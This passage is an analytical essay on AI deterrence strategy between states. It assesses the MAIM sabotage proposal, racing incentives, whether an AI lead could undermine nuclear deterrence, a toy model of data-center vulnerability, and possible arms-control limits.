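Each government would need to know roughly how close the other was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to spot. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them. The first Soviet atomic test was easier to detect. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British weather planes caught the radioactive debris on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe the evidence.

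Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real bid and never get another chance to stop it. Missing a real bid looks much worse, so a frightened government would lean toward attacking. Arnold describes a spiral, much like Schelling's burglar example, in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks "we're close", and so decides to attack first.

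Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that agreed warnings and inspections would make early, mistaken attacks less likely. This reply is fair but incomplete, because under MAIM, countries would also leave their projects exposed, which makes a mistaken attack more likely to succeed.

Inspections would help, but it is unclear how governments would get them. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to attack whenever a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know when that has happened. It would have to threaten something else, perhaps assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks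 much more like blackmail.

The line is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it where a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested what they meant. The comparison is weak because everybody would notice a national power failure, while AI's share of research can rise a little every month.

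MAIM also works only if AI improves at a moderate speed. If a recursion took days, a rival might not notice in time, and if progress were slow, the rival could keep up and would have little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave time to respond.

Sabotage could also lead to a wider war. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage isn't credible. Defenders of MAIM hope that starting with small, covert attacks would show resolve while leaving both sides time to stop.

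### Why denial may not deter

Even a credible threat might fail to stop a determined country. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

A little algebra shows how serious this is. Suppose that winning is worth *V*, the attempt costs *I*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. If staying out is worth nothing either way, the attempt is worthwhile as long as

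(1 − *s*)*V* > *I*,

or *s* < 1 − *I*/*V*. If winning is worth 100 times the investment, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter the attempt. If sabotage also led to a war that cost the developer as much as winning would have gained it, the required probability would fall to just under 50 percent.

MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the algebra, and doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. It says Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. If sabotage is that unreliable, states relying on MAIM would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous than attacking the project alone.

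Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that MAIM can be useful even against a country that insists on racing. The country would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. These benefits are more believable than full deterrence, but the race would continue under constant sabotage.

### Racing to a decisive lead

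A government can also move first by speeding up its own research, without attacking anyone. In a RAND model, governments weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks of hurrying. RAND reports that the result could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But if leaders think a rushed project is likely to go badly wrong, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Reassurance can then prevent a race, as it could have prevented the fight between Schelling's householder and burglar. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance isn't enough, and the two sides need some way to enforce restraint.

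The value of a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. Sam Altman has raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, the best Chinese open model's 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But if the follower sped up equally, it would reach the same point 93 days later. The leader would have to use those three months to widen the gap or hold the follower back.

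Three months is very little time to design, build and deploy new military hardware, though software weapons might take less time. The Modern War Institute essay notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could probably steal an American model given current security. Delaney, writing alone, warns that a stolen model might not be enough, because China has less computing power to run it on. A lead would be most dangerous if it were growing, if the follower could not catch up by theft, and if the leader could quickly turn it into military power.

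### Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

The most valuable use of such military power would be to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could retaliate. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks this could become realistic by the mid-2030s. An attacker today would have to prevent a launch on warning, find every submarine and mobile missile, destroy every silo, and stop any missiles that survived. It would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics. If AI did most of the engineering, the leader could afford enough satellites and undersea drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo.

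The argument depends on relative costs. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so an attacker can add missiles more cheaply than a defender can stop them. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that would require a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost about as much as a missile.

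Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by about 70 to 80 percent. Some of those savings are plausible. For example, the star trackers that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although the parts may cost only a few thousand.

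Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment have a different reason for doubt. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, they argue that even a 95 percent effective first strike would be a huge gamble. The remaining five percent would be about 90 of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, or about 30 warheads from China's arsenal. In either case, the surviving warheads could destroy many of the attacker's largest cities.

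A 95 percent average can also leave a large chance of a much worse result. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60 percent, and according to Winter-Levy a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each. It could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, so a president would have to rely on an untested estimate.

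The defender can also make an attack harder fairly cheaply, by hanging nets over roads or building decoy launchers. AI could help the defender too, for example by generating false signals for the attacker's sensors. Destroying the defender's leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the crew what to do if the government no longer exists.

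Like Jervis's argument, these reasons matter less to a leader who is already certain of war. In the full interview on 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy acknowledges that American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If missile defenses stopped nine in ten of Russia's 90 surviving warheads, nine would still get through, and a leader certain of war might accept that to avoid facing Russia's full force.

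Winter-Levy also worries about periods in which AI improves faster than a threatened country can adapt. Other countries would see thousands of new interceptors and have time to respond, but they might not notice if the United States got much better at analyzing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected.

Pimpale and the Carnegie researchers largely agree about what governments might do out of fear, long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a Texas National Security Review roundtable, lists similar responses, including launching on warning and letting commanders fire without orders from the capital. A lagging country would also have a motive to sabotage the leader's AI, though Pimpale thinks this could work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems.

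Secure nuclear forces would therefore weaken the case for MAIM. A country confident of its ability to retaliate has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less reason to attack it. Survivable Chinese and Russian submarines may do more to protect American data centers from sabotage by those countries than any agreement about AI.

### Is a data center a silo or an undefended city?

The Scowcroft Commission wanted weapons to be hard to destroy so that neither side would feel pressure to fire early. Under MAIM, countries would leave their most important AI projects open to disruption. Cold War policy combined both ideas, since the ABM Treaty left cities mostly undefended while submarines kept the means of retaliation safe. How these ideas apply to AI depends on whether a data center is more like a city or a submarine.

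Leaving cities undefended was stabilizing because an attacker gained no protection by destroying them. Destroying Leningrad would not have stopped any Soviet submarine from firing. But destroying a data center could protect the attacker if the AI inside was about to give its owner a decisive advantage. In this respect a data center is like a missile silo, and leaving it exposed rewards the side that strikes first.

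But a silo's owner can fire the missile within minutes. The owner of a half-trained model has no finished weapon to use, so it can instead speed up the work, skip safety tests or move the work somewhere safer. The pressure to act lasts for weeks or months instead of half an hour, which gives diplomats more time but also gives developers more time to cut corners.

Sabotaging a data center usually leaves the victim able to retaliate, because its spies, hackers and missiles are somewhere else, whereas destroying a silo removes a weapon that could have hit back. A defender of MAIM made this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay. If this is right, neither side can protect its own AI by attacking first, and the case for Arnold's spiral is much weaker. Data centers would become much more like silos if armed forces came to depend on them for cyberattacks, cyberdefense and targeting,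 because an attack could then cripple the victim's ability to respond.

For now, AI infrastructure is probably most like a weapons factory, which makes Iran's nuclear program a better precedent than missiles or cities. But the comparison leaves out the ordinary businesses and public services that run on the same machines. Delaney notes that an attack on AI infrastructure may look more escalatory than the attacker intends, because so much economic and military activity depends on it.

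Some RAND researchers draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. This is closer to what Scowcroft wanted. But a resilient project could leave a terrified rival with fewer mild options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

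### A toy measure of vulnerability

A count of computing power doesn't measure how vulnerable that power is to attack. In an invented example, two rivals have 100 units each, but one keeps everything at a single site and the other spreads it evenly over ten. Each attack has a 0.8 chance of completely disabling one site.

The two are numerically equal, but an attack disables an average of 80 units at the one-site rival and only 8 at the ten-site rival. The table shows the average result if each can attack once. In its last two rows, a side's chance of success falls in proportion to the computing power it has already lost.

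| What happens | One-site rival has left | Ten-site rival has left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Both attack, using means kept outside the data centers | 20 | 92 |
| One-site rival goes first, with attacks run from the data centers | 26 | 92 |
| Ten-site rival goes first, with attacks run from the data centers | 20 | 98 |

If the means of attack are outside the data centers, going first does not reduce either side's losses. If attacks run from the data centers, each side loses less by going first. The one-site rival loses 74 units if it goes first and 80 if it goes second, a ratio of 0.92. The ten-site rival loses 1.6 units if it goes first and 8 if it goes second, a ratio of 0.20, because its attack will probably knock out the only site that could support a reply. Going first reduces each rival's losses by the same amount, about 6.4 units. The ten-site rival therefore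 appears to be under more pressure to go first when measured by the ratio, but not when measured by the difference.

The second row of the table is more worrying. The two rivals start with equal computing power, but the one with ten sites ends with more than four times as much as the other, whoever attacks first. If it cares mainly about being ahead, it can gain from starting a campaign of sabotage even when it knows that the victim will hit back.

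If both rivals had one site, an exchange would leave each with 20 units on average. This is roughly the mutual exposure that MAIM calls for, but there is a 32 percent chance that one would lose everything and the other nothing. If both had ten sites, each would keep at least 90 units and neither could lead by more than 10. Resilience on both sides is therefore safer in this example, but two countries that started with one site each could pass through the lopsided arrangement if one dispersed before the other.

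Value per target and the disadvantage of waiting thus carry over from missiles fairly well, but the way damage is measured does not. A destroyed warhead is gone, but a developer can keep copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and restart from the last good version, so attacks on AI cause delay. Suppose a project has six months of training left and can shift its work evenly among ten sites. Losing one site would slow it by about 20 days. A rival 93 days behind would have to disable four of the ten to catch up. The rival might do better to steal the weights, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

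The exchange ratio doesn't apply to an AI rivalry, because an attacker uses up none of its own computing power. It may lose secret access to a network, or some ordinary missiles, but there is no meaningful ratio between those losses and the computing power it destroys. De-MIRVing can make an attacker use up more warheads than it destroys, while dispersing data centers only reduces the gain from an attack. Deterring an attack therefore also depends on fear of retaliation.

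Even the number of aimpoints is uncertain. Ten buildings are ten targets for missiles but may be closer to one target for a cyberattack if they all run the same software. MIRI points out that differences in hardware and operators make it hard for one attack to reach everything, so such differences may protect a country more than distance between sites.

### What could an agreement limit?

Governments would first have to decide whether they wanted more exposure or less. An agreement based on MAIM would keep the largest training projects at a few known, unhardened sites. One based on resilience would limit the share of a country's computing power at any single site. Either could be partly verified, because satellites can detect large data centers and inspectors could count the chips inside. Both sides would need to change their forces at about the same pace to avoid the lopsided stage in the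 toy example.

MIRI favors limits that apply much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on the concentration of computing power that leading models require. These limits are easier to monitor than a limit on automated research and leave more time to respond to a violation. But they would also delay useful AI, and countries would have to accept them before the danger was obvious.

Transparency could include tracking the location of chips and inspecting data centers, both of which Hendrycks and Khoja support. But inspectors could establish less than they did under nuclear treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.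 No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal limits may be premature and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research.

A promise to remain vulnerable to cyberattack would be especially hard to verify. An inspector who could confirm that a data center's defenses were weak would probably learn how to break in. Criminals and other countries could also exploit the weakness, whereas going without missile defenses did not make a city more vulnerable to crime. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt, and it seems the least attractive of them.

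A limit on the pace of AI development would address the fear of a sudden lead more directly, by giving a lagging country longer to notice and respond. Perplexity is one possible measure of that pace. A ban on fully automated AI research would more closely target the danger that worries Hendrycks and Khoja, but inspectors would need access to a company's research records to judge how much of the work people had done.

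None of this would protect nuclear forces from satellites and interceptors that already existed. Pimpale suggests limiting those too, or the computing power that goes into military research, but thinks the leading country would have no incentive to agree. That is too pessimistic, because by Pimpale's own account the leader's rivals might respond by building more weapons and preparing to launch on warning, which would endanger the leader as well. The United States also accepted the ABM Treaty when it had its own missile defense program to trade.

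An agreement would still miss saved copies of a model, because their owner could hide them indefinitely and make more in minutes. Inspectors have a better chance of finding the spare chips that a country would need to run those copies. An agreement that counted only the machines in use would therefore leave out the part of the reserve that is easiest to check.
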